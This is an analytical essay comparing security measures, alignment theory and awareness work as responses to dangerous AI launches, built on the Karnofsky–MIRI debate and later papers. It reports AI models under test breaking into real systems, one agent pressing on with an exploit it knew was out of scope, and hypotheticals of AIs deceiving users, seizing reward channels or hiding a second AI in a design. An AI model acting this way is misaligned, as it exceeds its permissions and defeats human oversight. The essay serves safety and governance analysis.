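# Stopping unsafe AI agent launches, or developing alignment theory and raising awareness: how the responses to AI risk compare

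## Three responses to a dangerous launch

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the worry that people would launch dangerous AI systems in a race for power. He wrote that the appropriate defence was "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". An agent-AI, or AI agent, is a system that acts towards a goal. Karnofsky preferred such measures to developing a theory of safe goals for AI systems or raising awareness of that theory among the people who build them. All three responses still have advocates, who compete for much the same money and staff.

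Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong explained why GiveWell would not recommend that donors support the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. Karnofsky summarized the institute's argument roughly as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act to maximize the score. Humans will not be able to stop it. Human values are a tiny part of what a utility function could reward, so unless the designers take great care, the AGI will in effect wipe out humanity. The institute therefore wanted to develop "Friendliness theory", which would help designers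 choose a utility function reasonably in harmony with what people want. It could then build a safe AGI itself or give the theory to other teams.

Karnofsky made the remark about security measures in response to an objection. He had suggested that developers build AI systems that only give advice, and some people replied that teams in a race would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply Friendliness theory. Within months, two of the institute's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, published replies defending the need for specialists in safe AI design.

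Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed the choice between theory and awareness a year earlier, in a phone call and a long series of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. But when Karnofsky made him choose, Tallinn ranked practical safety techniques above awareness. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to whatever researchers ended up building.

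### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed the tool-AI as an alternative to the agent-AI. Both use the available data to calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity. An agent-AI then carries out that action, while a tool-AI displays it, along with its likely consequences and other promising options, and leaves every action to a person.

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

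In an email to Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a few lines of code. In mathematical notation they come to this:

a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), over all actions a in A

Here A is a fixed list of possible actions and D is a fixed body of data. The function f predicts the outcome of action a. The function U, which the program constructs from the user's request, scores that outcome, and a* is the action with the highest score. The last instruction in Karnofsky's program is to report a*. If the instruction were to execute a* instead, the tool would be an agent.

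Tallinn saw that someone could turn the predictor into an agent just by attaching a "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy. If so, whether a system counts as a tool or an agent depends less on its core model than on what people have connected to it, which they can change at any time.

A tool-AI, which has no goals of its own, also differs from what the institute called an Oracle AI, which Karnofsky understood as a system that has goals but is confined by its makers to answering questions. He still told Tallinn that a Google Maps-style AGI would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

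Commercial AI has since become largely agentic, at least at work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex, OpenAI's product for delegating coding and office tasks to an agent, accounted for 63.3% of the output from organisations' Codex and ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, compared with 16.5% for individuals. The two products overlap in their use of tools. ChatGPT counts as the conversational product, but in one week that June, 21.9% of its turns called on at least one outside tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns.

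### The responses and the kinds of launch

In this comparison, security measures include control over who may use a model, monitoring of what it does, and legal powers to forbid or delay its use. They also include protection of the model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Alignment theory is work on the principles that would make those goals safe. It is the modern name for what the institute called Friendliness theory, and it is narrower than alignment research, which also includes experiments on existing models. Awareness work aims to inform people about AI risk and move them to act. In 2011 Tallinn mainly had AI developers in mind, who in his experience often did not know about the problem. The audience now also includes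 officials and the general public.

The categories overlap a little, because safety research can produce security measures. Tallinn hoped, for example, that the institute would develop a "tripwire", a mechanism that automatically shuts down an AGI if its behaviour strays from expected norms.

"Launch" needs a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. Karnofsky imagined a programmer unleashing an AGI on the world, but in practice an AI system can start to act outside its developer's full supervision in at least four ways.

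Public release is the familiar kind of launch. The model usually stays on the developer's own servers and customers send requests to it, so the developer can withdraw it later. Restricted access, where only vetted users may send requests, is also a launch, but a smaller one.

Internal use attracts less attention. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it does real work. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company may let the system modify experimental code or start training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot would not be able to do. Internal use often comes before release, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a later revision, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's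 GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used before the public could. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an introduction to the governance of internal use, predicts that the most advanced future systems will also run first inside the companies that develop them.

A test of an AI model becomes a launch when the model has real tools and a route to real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had also gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic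 and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. This error let the models reach real systems without any decision to release them.

The remaining kind of launch is the spread of the model's weights. A developer may publish them, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download it and nobody can recall the copies. A thief may also steal the weights, and the developer then has no control over what happens to them.

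Legal definitions do not always follow these distinctions. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), regulates frontier models (the most capable general models of their time). It defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. A test on a partner's computers would therefore not normally count as deployment in California, even if the model broke into someone else's systems during the test. For internal use, the law separately requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from that use, and to publish how they protect unreleased weights. One of the law's triggers is using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define this.

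### From building to harm

A launch leads to lasting damage only at the end of a chain of events:

1. Someone builds a capable agent.
2. Someone who controls the agent decides to launch it.
3. Nobody stops the launch.
4. The agent acts harmfully.
5. Nobody contains the harm.

Let p₁ be the probability that someone builds the agent, p₂ the probability that someone decides to launch it once it exists, and so on down the list, with each probability conditional on the earlier events. The probability of uncontained harm from one project is then p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. Halving any of these numbers halves the result. In principle, a response's effect therefore depends only on how much it lowers the product, regardless of which probability it reduces.

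Security measures work mainly by stopping launches. For example, a regulator can forbid a release, or good security can keep the weights from being stolen. These measures can also help contain harm after a launch, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may notice a problem and cut off access. The developer can't do this once the weights have been published or stolen.

Alignment theory concerns how an agent behaves once it is running. If the theory is right and the developer applies it, the launch goes ahead and the agent behaves well. But an agent may cause harm either by pursuing goals that nobody meant to give it, which is the problem Friendliness theory set out to solve, or by doing what a malicious person tells it to do. A developer can try to build an agent that refuses malicious users, but if the developer is malicious, aligning the agent with the developer's intentions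 does not prevent harm.

Of the three responses, awareness work can take effect earliest. A developer who takes the danger seriously may decide not to build the agent, or may build it but delay its launch. Officials who understand the risk may also create powers to block launches, and donors who understand it may fund alignment research. These indirect effects make awareness work hard to assess on its own, because when a legislature passes a law, it is seldom clear how much credit belongs to the people who spent years explaining the problem.

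Real events fit the chain imperfectly. When weights are stolen, the thief decides whether to launch. In Anthropic's tests, the cause was a mistake rather than a decision, and the greedy programmer Karnofsky had in mind in 2012 was not involved. Better security around test environments would help with such accidents, and more careful developers might too.

The product also describes a single project, whereas many companies build and launch agents repeatedly. If each of 100 launches carried an independent 1% chance of uncontained harm, the chance of at least one such event would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are invented, and real launches are not independent, since developers copy one another's methods and mistakes. Still, a response that works once may do little good if it fails on the fiftieth attempt or in another country.

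### Yardsticks for the comparison

Effectiveness is how much a response lowers the probability of uncontained harm once it is in place. Tractability is how much progress one can expect from a given amount of extra effort. A complete theory of safe goals might be highly effective but so difficult that another hundred researchers would bring it hardly any closer. A legislature might pass a reporting rule in a few weeks without changing any developer's plans.

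Timing includes how long a response takes to start working and how long its protection lasts. Restricting access to a model, for example, protects only until another model can do the same things. Forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive matter to the decision of when to start, but they do not settle it. In 2011 Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky thought the estimate reasonable. They still disagreed about whether to work on safety theory straight away, because Karnofsky expected researchers to have much better tools by the time anyone needed the results.

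Cost means money, staff time, and the good a model would have done if its developer had not held it back. Some of the people who go without the model may have wanted it for protection, such as engineers looking for security holes in their own software.

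## The case for stopping unsafe launches

Karnofsky's remark about security measures was the conclusion of a short argument about who would launch a dangerous agent, and why. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. By conventional standards, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure that it will help rather than harm.
2. A programmer who launches an AGI as an agent to gain power is deliberately ignoring that standard.
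3. Applying a theory of safe goals would slow the project greatly, as ordinary testing would, so this programmer will not apply it.
4. The theory therefore does nothing about this programmer, and neither does publicity for it. A security measure can work without the programmer's cooperation.

Few engineers would dispute the standard of caution, but it is harder to say who has broken it. A company that tests a model for months before releasing it will think it has been careful enough. Developers also have to let an agent act somewhere before they can be sure it is safe, and even a test can go wrong, as it did when Anthropic's test environment turned out to have an internet connection.

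Someone who hopes to rule with the help of an AI system also has a strong reason to take care that it obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that people could not use an AGI to set up a dictatorship, for example, unless it reliably acted on their goals. Governments already use alignment techniques for political control, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a chatbot gives "safe" answers, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it should refuse. About half of the prompts it should refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

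Karnofsky was probably wrong that power-seekers would ignore alignment altogether, because they will use whatever makes a system obey them. But they have much less reason to fund the parts of alignment that protect everyone else, and the argument still works for those parts.

A bigger gap is that a careful developer can still be mistaken. American scientists calculated that the thermonuclear bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute, but both did. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had done their calculations and would surely have welcomed a better theory.

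Security measures can catch some such mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information assess the leading AI companies' systems and practices and verify their safety claims. Auditors can do this without knowing whether a developer is greedy or mistaken. But an auditor who shared the bomb designers' assumption about lithium would have approved the test.

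Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on theory to restrain reckless people, but it doesn't justify withholding theory from careful people. Karnofsky separately worried that the careful people's theory would be wrong.

### Untested theory

Karnofsky imagined that the Singularity Institute had built an AGI and had a formal argument that the AGI's goals were safe. The institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky estimated that if the institute then switched the AGI on, the probability of an outcome about as bad as an unfriendly AGI would bring was more than 90%, but admitted having no tight argument for this figure.

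It rested mostly on the number of places where an error could go unnoticed. The formal description of the goals might not capture the values the designers had in mind. It might capture them perfectly, but the values themselves might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the goals might be fine but the system's model of the world flawed, in a way that appears only after the system has greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own account, even a small error in any of these could be fatal. Karnofsky's general intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

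To illustrate the worry, Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a programmer who has worked on cryptography. Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe, but that the proof or its definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. This happens often with security proofs in cryptography, even after decades of practice.

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives several examples. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system in which the sender squares the message m and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number n:

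c = m² mod n

Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently recover the message m from the ciphertext c could also efficiently factor n, which mathematicians believe to be infeasible when n is large enough. Ron Rivest soon noticed that the proof, though correct, did not cover an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. Such an attacker picks a random number r, computes r² mod n, and gets the user to decrypt the result. The user returns some number s whose square leaves the same remainder. About half the time, s is neither r nor −r modulo n, and the greatest common divisor of r − s and n is then a factor of n, which lets the attacker decrypt any message encrypted with n.

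Other proofs are wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature system with a proof of its security. Two years later another team showed how to break it, and the four-page proof was found to contain an error nobody had noticed.

MIRI, as the institute was called by then, accepted most of this. It agreed that nobody can be certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a proof has no mistakes, and it thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security. But it argued that having a proof still gives more confidence than having none: "If we prove it correct, it might work." MIRI thought that a friendly AI definitely would not work without a proof.

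This reply is compatible with Karnofsky's estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI built without any theory would have a 99% chance of ending in disaster, and that a good theory would reduce this to 90%. The theory would make a good outcome ten times as likely, but switching the system on would still be mad. If the 90% figure is anywhere near right, it is a reason to block even well-meant launches, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on theory.

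Developers now release models one after another and learn from the failures, which is the sort of correction Karnofsky thought was missing. This eases the worry about systems whose mistakes people can survive, but it helps much less with the first system whose mistakes they cannot reverse.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects newer results that support the same conclusion. One is that deciding whether a simple kind of neural network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. For more general systems the question is undecidable, so no procedure can answer it in every case. These are worst-case results, and a particular system may be much easier to check. The Guaranteed Safe AI research programme would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and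 a program that verifies the system against both. Großmann objects that its guarantees would hold only if the specification and the world model were right, and Karnofsky expected errors in both.

Großmann also cites a proof that, for sufficiently general systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm. This limits security measures too, especially monitors that must judge each action. It matters less for measures that deny the agent access to something, because nobody then has to predict what the agent would have done with it.

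### A second system

If AI is dangerous by default, knowing how to build a safe one is not enough, because somebody must also keep every other developer from building an unsafe one. The blogger dynomight illustrates this in *The second system problem* with a scenario in which a careful developer solves the alignment problem and builds a harmless system. Another developer sees how useful it is, builds one with less care, and everyone dies. Laws, secrecy or control of hardware might prevent the second system, but they have little to do with alignment.

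One reply is that the safe AI could act as a guardian and stop the dangerous ones. dynomight objects that many ways of making an AI safe also make it a poor guardian. If its makers have limited its abilities, a rival without those limits will outsmart it. If it can only answer questions, it cannot act in time. A guardian that could really protect people might need control of weapons systems and constant monitoring of the biosphere, and even then it could lose to a later system built without its restrictions. The plan would therefore work only if the guardian forbids everyone else to build new AI systems, if its head start is too large for anyone to close, or if safety happens not to reduce effectiveness.

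The argument rests on the assumption that one unsafe system is enough to cause disaster even when many safe ones oppose it. This may be false, because a careless developer with fewer computers and less skill might produce a system that well-behaved ones could contain. Whether they could depends on whether attack is easier than defence, which nobody knows for technologies that do not exist yet.

A reader of dynomight's post thought prevention was basically impossible in the long run and would burden ethical developers more than underground developers who evade the rules. The reader preferred making society harder to damage, for example by tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials. That would help against other dangers too, but it is less reassuring against an attacker much more intelligent than the defenders.

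### Surveillance and upkeep

dynomight's argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. One imagined example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point draw a black ball, and that civilization will then almost certainly be devastated unless it has become far better at policing individuals and at getting states to cooperate. In the worst cases this would mean watching nearly everything that everyone does, under something like a world government.

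Many people see the risk of tyranny as a strong objection to relying on security measures. A state that can watch everybody can also crush its opponents, and a world government that went bad would leave nowhere to escape to. The measures could then take away people's control over their own future, which is the harm they are meant to prevent AI systems from causing.

The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many people can launch the dangerous thing. Almost anyone can get glass and batteries, but building a frontier model currently takes a large data centre and specialized staff. Inspectors would therefore have to watch a modest number of companies and chip shipments, much as they watch nuclear plants today. This would be intrusive for the companies but would hardly affect anyone else. The argument gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper, and it fails for a model whose weights are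 already public, because finding every copy would mean searching private computers.

The other objection is that security work never ends, whereas a theory only has to be found once. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the study of internal deployment, accepted this in a 2025 essay and argued that AI safety is an ongoing institutional struggle rather than a technical problem that somebody will solve. Großmann takes a similar view. Societies keep up some such efforts for generations, such as air traffic control and food inspection, although they also let such efforts lapse when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Theory needs upkeep too, because every new developer has to learn it, apply it correctly and keep applying it when a competitor does not.

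### Malicious users of aligned agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add a problem that would remain even if every developer used a perfect alignment theory. An AGI that could dominate humanity for its own reasons could also do so for its owners. If an AI system's alignment target (the people whose goals it serves) is a small group, better alignment gives that group more power over everyone else.

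As the two authors note, this does not follow from the idea of alignment alone, since AI could in principle be aligned with everyone whose interests matter. But existing techniques work for whoever applies them. A user may find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. A designer, or a government that controls the designer, can retrain a well-behaved model to serve new goals with the same methods that made it well behaved. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a method for training models on written principles, acknowledges that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

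A highly capable agent with a robust goal of resisting misuse might refuse to help people who try to misuse it. But many customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and safety researchers often want one that people can correct. Being correctable also makes an assistant easier to repurpose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several influential techniques probably lower the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter necessarily speculative.

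By contrast, they expect most governance measures to lower at least one of these risks without raising the other. Their examples include outside risk assessments before release, identity checks on customers and clearer liability for harm. They make an exception for restrictions on model weights, which make misuse by strangers harder but concentrate power in the few organizations that hold the weights. A security measure that stops every launch except the government's own would leave the risk of dictatorship unchanged.

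### Limits that do not depend on the model's goals

Karnofsky wrote about stopping a launch outright. Most current proposals are more gradual and would limit what an agent can access and who can use it, whatever its goals are.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why stopping unsafe launches appeals to people. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found that the agents knew their developers did not intend it. One agent continued despite knowing this. As Großmann recounts, it wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue".

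The oldest remedy is the principle of least privilege, which security engineers formalized in the 1970s. Under this principle, each user or program gets only the permissions its job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends it to agents, whose permissions should shrink or grow with the task. Under its guidance, the organization that deploys an agent sets the limits and decides which actions need fresh approval. Cloud platforms supply closed-off environments with restricted access to files and networks.

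Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested limiting an agent's permissions to those each task needs, using 600 office tasks set in a fictional company. A small language model read each task and predicted which of 15 permissions the agent would need. The agent then received only the predicted permissions that its department was allowed. Noyan weighted each permission by risk and compared the agent's total with that of an agent that held all 15. Departmental limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the task-by-task prediction raised the reduction to 84.4%.

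At the setting Noyan recommended, 21% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this figure below 10%. The measure of exposure also counts a wrongly refused permission as a success, and an attacker who can tamper with the task description can make the predictor grant too many permissions. When the predictor was out of action, an additional set of fixed prohibitions cut the exposure of three departments by only 11.5–13.6%, while blocking between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks.

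Noyan's central point is still a good one: an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however well it reasons. But it may steal one, or combine permissions that look harmless separately. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it.

Ordinary products are some way behind even this. The agent program IronClaw, for example, has just four broad permissions for its tools, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Asking people to approve each action doesn't solve the problem either, because they tire of the requests and start granting everything. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, after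 a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about threats and incidents. One co-author co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

Permissions limit the agent, and tiered access limits the people who use it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Model weights |
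|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, anonymously if they like | Public |
| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Public or restricted |
| 3 | Frontier systems | Vetted organizations, with full records of use | Not public |

A regulator would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest score would decide its tier. A fairly weak agent that can acquire resources or start copies of itself could therefore end up in tier 3. Toh and Jain want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to make these decisions, because developers would be judging their own products and legislation is slow and coarse.

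The tiered scheme would keep frontier weights private because a developer that publishes them can no longer intervene. Testing a model before publication does not help much, because others can change it afterwards. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. The scheme's obvious weak points are the tests that assign a model to its tier and the possibility that someone publishes an equally capable substitute.

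Some of the means to stop unsafe launches already exist. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four large AI platforms and found that all four verify customer accounts and keep records of requests, though less rigorously than a bank would. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google normally keeps its logs for 90. Google DeepMind's plan against misuse, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), centres on blocking malicious people's access to dangerous capabilities. The paper treats misaligned systems separately, and its measures against them include hardening the environments in which they act.

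It is unclear whether the controls are strong enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one developer's plan, which promised identity checks for heavy users and extreme isolation of the model weights, and gave it 0% for proof that these measures would suffice. Karnofsky's complaint about untested theory also applies to untested security, although a company can at least test its security by hiring people to try to break in.

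### Careers and funding

If security and governance can do more than alignment, it seems to follow that they should get people and money first. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (sammyboiz, 2024) made this case to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported AI safety work. The post argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable and so brings AGI closer. It adds that outsiders can do little with the best models, which are inside the leading companies, and that a company in a race may ignore an outsider's safeguard because using it would take time and effort. This last point is similar to Karnofsky's, but is about a competitive company instead of the greedy programmer. The post proposes an international treaty to pause or slow AI development.

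One commenter objected that alignment had turned out easier than people feared, since the language models of the day did not resist being shut down. Another replied that this did not contradict the post, because governance would be the better approach whether alignment was hard or easy. The first commenter accepted that, but pointed out that the right policies still depend on the difficulty, since governments need ways to delay AI if alignment is hard but should concentrate on rogue users and the risk of war if it is easy. Good rules are therefore difficult to choose without some idea of how alignment is going, which is a reason to keep funding people who study it.

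The careers organization 80,000 Hours now recommends technical governance, which applies technical knowledge to AI policy, as possibly the best way to have a social impact for people who are well suited to it. As a sign of political support, it cites the US House of Representatives' 369 to 22 vote in January 2026 to pass a bill closing a loophole in the controls on advanced AI chips. The vote suggests that people doing this work can find allies, although a vote in one chamber does not stop a launch.

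Probably the strongest reason to favour governance at the margin is that it seldom reduces one catastrophic risk by increasing another, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue. Großmann adds that waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come would delay measures people need now. Neither argument shows that a particular researcher should change jobs. A good neural network researcher may be a poor lobbyist, and several of the security measures above, including Noyan's permission system, need technical researchers to make them work.

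## The case for alignment theory

In their 2012 reply to Karnofsky for the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser disputed his idea that developers could avoid much of the danger by building tools instead of agents. If a tool needs a theory of safe goals as much as an agent does, careful developers need the theory whichever they build, and somebody has to work it out. The reply hardly discussed security measures, a later step in Karnofsky's argument.

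### Problems inside a tool

Yudkowsky objected that Karnofsky had described a tool-AI in English without designing one. He wrote that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else was "just more English". Karnofsky's short program relied on one function to work out what the user wants and another to predict the outcome of any action. It also needed a way to choose among the actions and explain the choice. Nobody knew how to write any of these for a system more intelligent than people.

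Take the choosing step. Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, but even a route planner cannot check every route. One standard method, weighted A* search, repeatedly extends whichever partial route has the lowest value of

g + w × h

A route planner can rank partial routes by adding the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. Multiplying the estimate by a number w above 1 speeds up the search. If the original estimate is never too high, the finished route costs at most w times as much as the cheapest one. Many routes may meet that standard, and the details of the algorithm determine which one it returns. This hardly matters on a road map, but a general planner would search through everything people might do, and it could return a plan that scores well for reasons its designers never considered.

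Explaining the plan is no easier. The true explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. Users of a far more capable tool would soon have to accept its plans on trust or reject them. The obvious remedy is to reward the system for explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky used an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show what might result.

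A patient asks an AI system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and certain, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

A little arithmetic shows why a reward for accuracy could favour this report. A common rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0. Suppose that with treatment the patient would have a 70% chance of recovery. A report that gives this figure has an expected score of

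0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61

The report of near-certain death scores ln 0.99999, or about −0.00001, because it brings about the death it predicts. The system harms the patient without being told to, because its forecast affects the outcome and the scoring rule doesn't account for that effect.

Changing the reward replaces one problem with another. A system rewarded for good outcomes instead of accuracy may tell the patient something false if that leads to whatever it counts as good. A system rewarded for the patient's happiness may recommend drugs.

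Karnofsky partly answered this in his original post. The kind of tool he described only summarizes its calculation and is not instructed to choose the summary for its effect on the reader, so it would not produce the deadly report. The example applies only to tools whose explanations somebody has optimized, a large class that includes today's chatbots, which developers train partly on how people rate their answers.

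Karnofsky also pointed out that ordinary programmers had often made complicated software understandable to its users. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the algorithm that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and anyone would struggle to say why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good displays for explaining its predictions, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

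The two sides met in October 2013 to debate. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. Karnofsky came with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements, and Open Philanthropy hosts the transcript.

Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria. The design works, but it also contains the seed of a second AI, labelled as something like an efficiency modulator. The explanation is too long for people to follow, but they build the facility anyway. Amodei doubted that the second AI could go unnoticed, because the system's forecasts would differ depending on whether it was there, and a decent tool for displaying those forecasts would reveal it. Yudkowsky conceded that if friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected,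 it would be because people had found it easier to see inside the systems.

The underlying disagreement about tools was probably whether people can reliably read a system's plans and reasoning. If they can, separating advice from action gives them a chance to stop a bad plan. Otherwise, human approval adds little protection.

### Specialists

Yudkowsky concluded that the world needs people who can read the mathematics of a design and predict what the finished system would do. His usual example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Yudkowsky describes a specialist who studies the equations and sees that the agent would try to seize control of its reward channel. The equations also sharply separate the agent from the world, so the agent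 might drop an anvil on its own head. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter accepted after some discussion that AIXI would kill its users to control the reward, while most other inventors, when shown a flaw, just said that this was not what they had meant.

Yudkowsky thought the same skills would apply to both tools and agents, just as an analyst who can improve orange sales can also work for a banana company. He thought specialists would compare the dangers of different designs and might even recommend a tool.

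This is a good argument for having experts. It also helps the case for security measures, because a regulator with the power to block dangerous launches needs advice on which ones are dangerous. It is a weaker argument for the theory MIRI wanted, because people can also become specialists in what can go wrong by attacking finished models to find their faults, without ever proving a theorem.

### The seventh team

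Muehlhauser also argued that people will want to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh may build an agent and destroy the world.

Muehlhauser aimed this at voluntary restraint, but it applies just as well to security measures. Suppose seven teams could each build a dangerous agent, and that security measures stop each one independently with probability 0.95. The probability that they stop all seven is

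0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

A barrier that stops each of seven teams 19 times out of 20 would fail at least once in about 30% of cases if its failures are independent. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic. If one law covers all seven teams and either works or fails for all of them together, the probability of stopping them all could be as high as 95%.

A theory has the same weakness if every team must choose to use it, which is a problem for Muehlhauser. Let q be the probability that a team adopts the theory and applies it correctly. If the teams decide independently, the probability that all seven do so is q⁷, which is again about 0.70 when q is 0.95. The theory is better than the barrier only if a team is more likely to adopt it and apply it correctly than security measures are to stop that team.

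It gains one if the first aligned system can prevent the others from launching anything dangerous. Let g be the probability that it can and does. If it fails to, the other six teams must each use the theory, and the probability of a good outcome becomes

P = q × (g + (1 − g) × q⁶)

With q at 0.95, P rises from 0.70 when g is 0 to 0.82 when g is 0.5 and 0.95 when g is 1. So the case for theory depends heavily on g, and dynomight's objection that safe systems may make poor guardians is a reason to think g is low.

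The formula also holds only if the first team to finish is as careful as the rest. If applying the theory takes time, as Karnofsky expected, the first team may well be one that skipped that step. If the first team has only a 0.5 probability of using the theory properly, even a perfect guardian gives a good outcome only half the time, which is worse than the imperfect barrier.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one successful group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everybody. Speeding up a desirable technology needs only a local strategy. Slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and halting it tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky thought impossible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing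 through a global political change.

Yudkowsky favoured the local strategy because he expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence. The first system past some threshold would then decide the outcome for everyone, so friendly AI would have to work only once, but on the first try and before anyone finished a less careful system. If no sharp jump came, he thought people could still switch to making most AI systems friendly without wasting the earlier technical work. This fallback works only if a single unfriendly system among many friendly ones cannot cause a global catastrophe, and Yudkowsky stressed that people cannot simply decide to make that true.

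### Permanence

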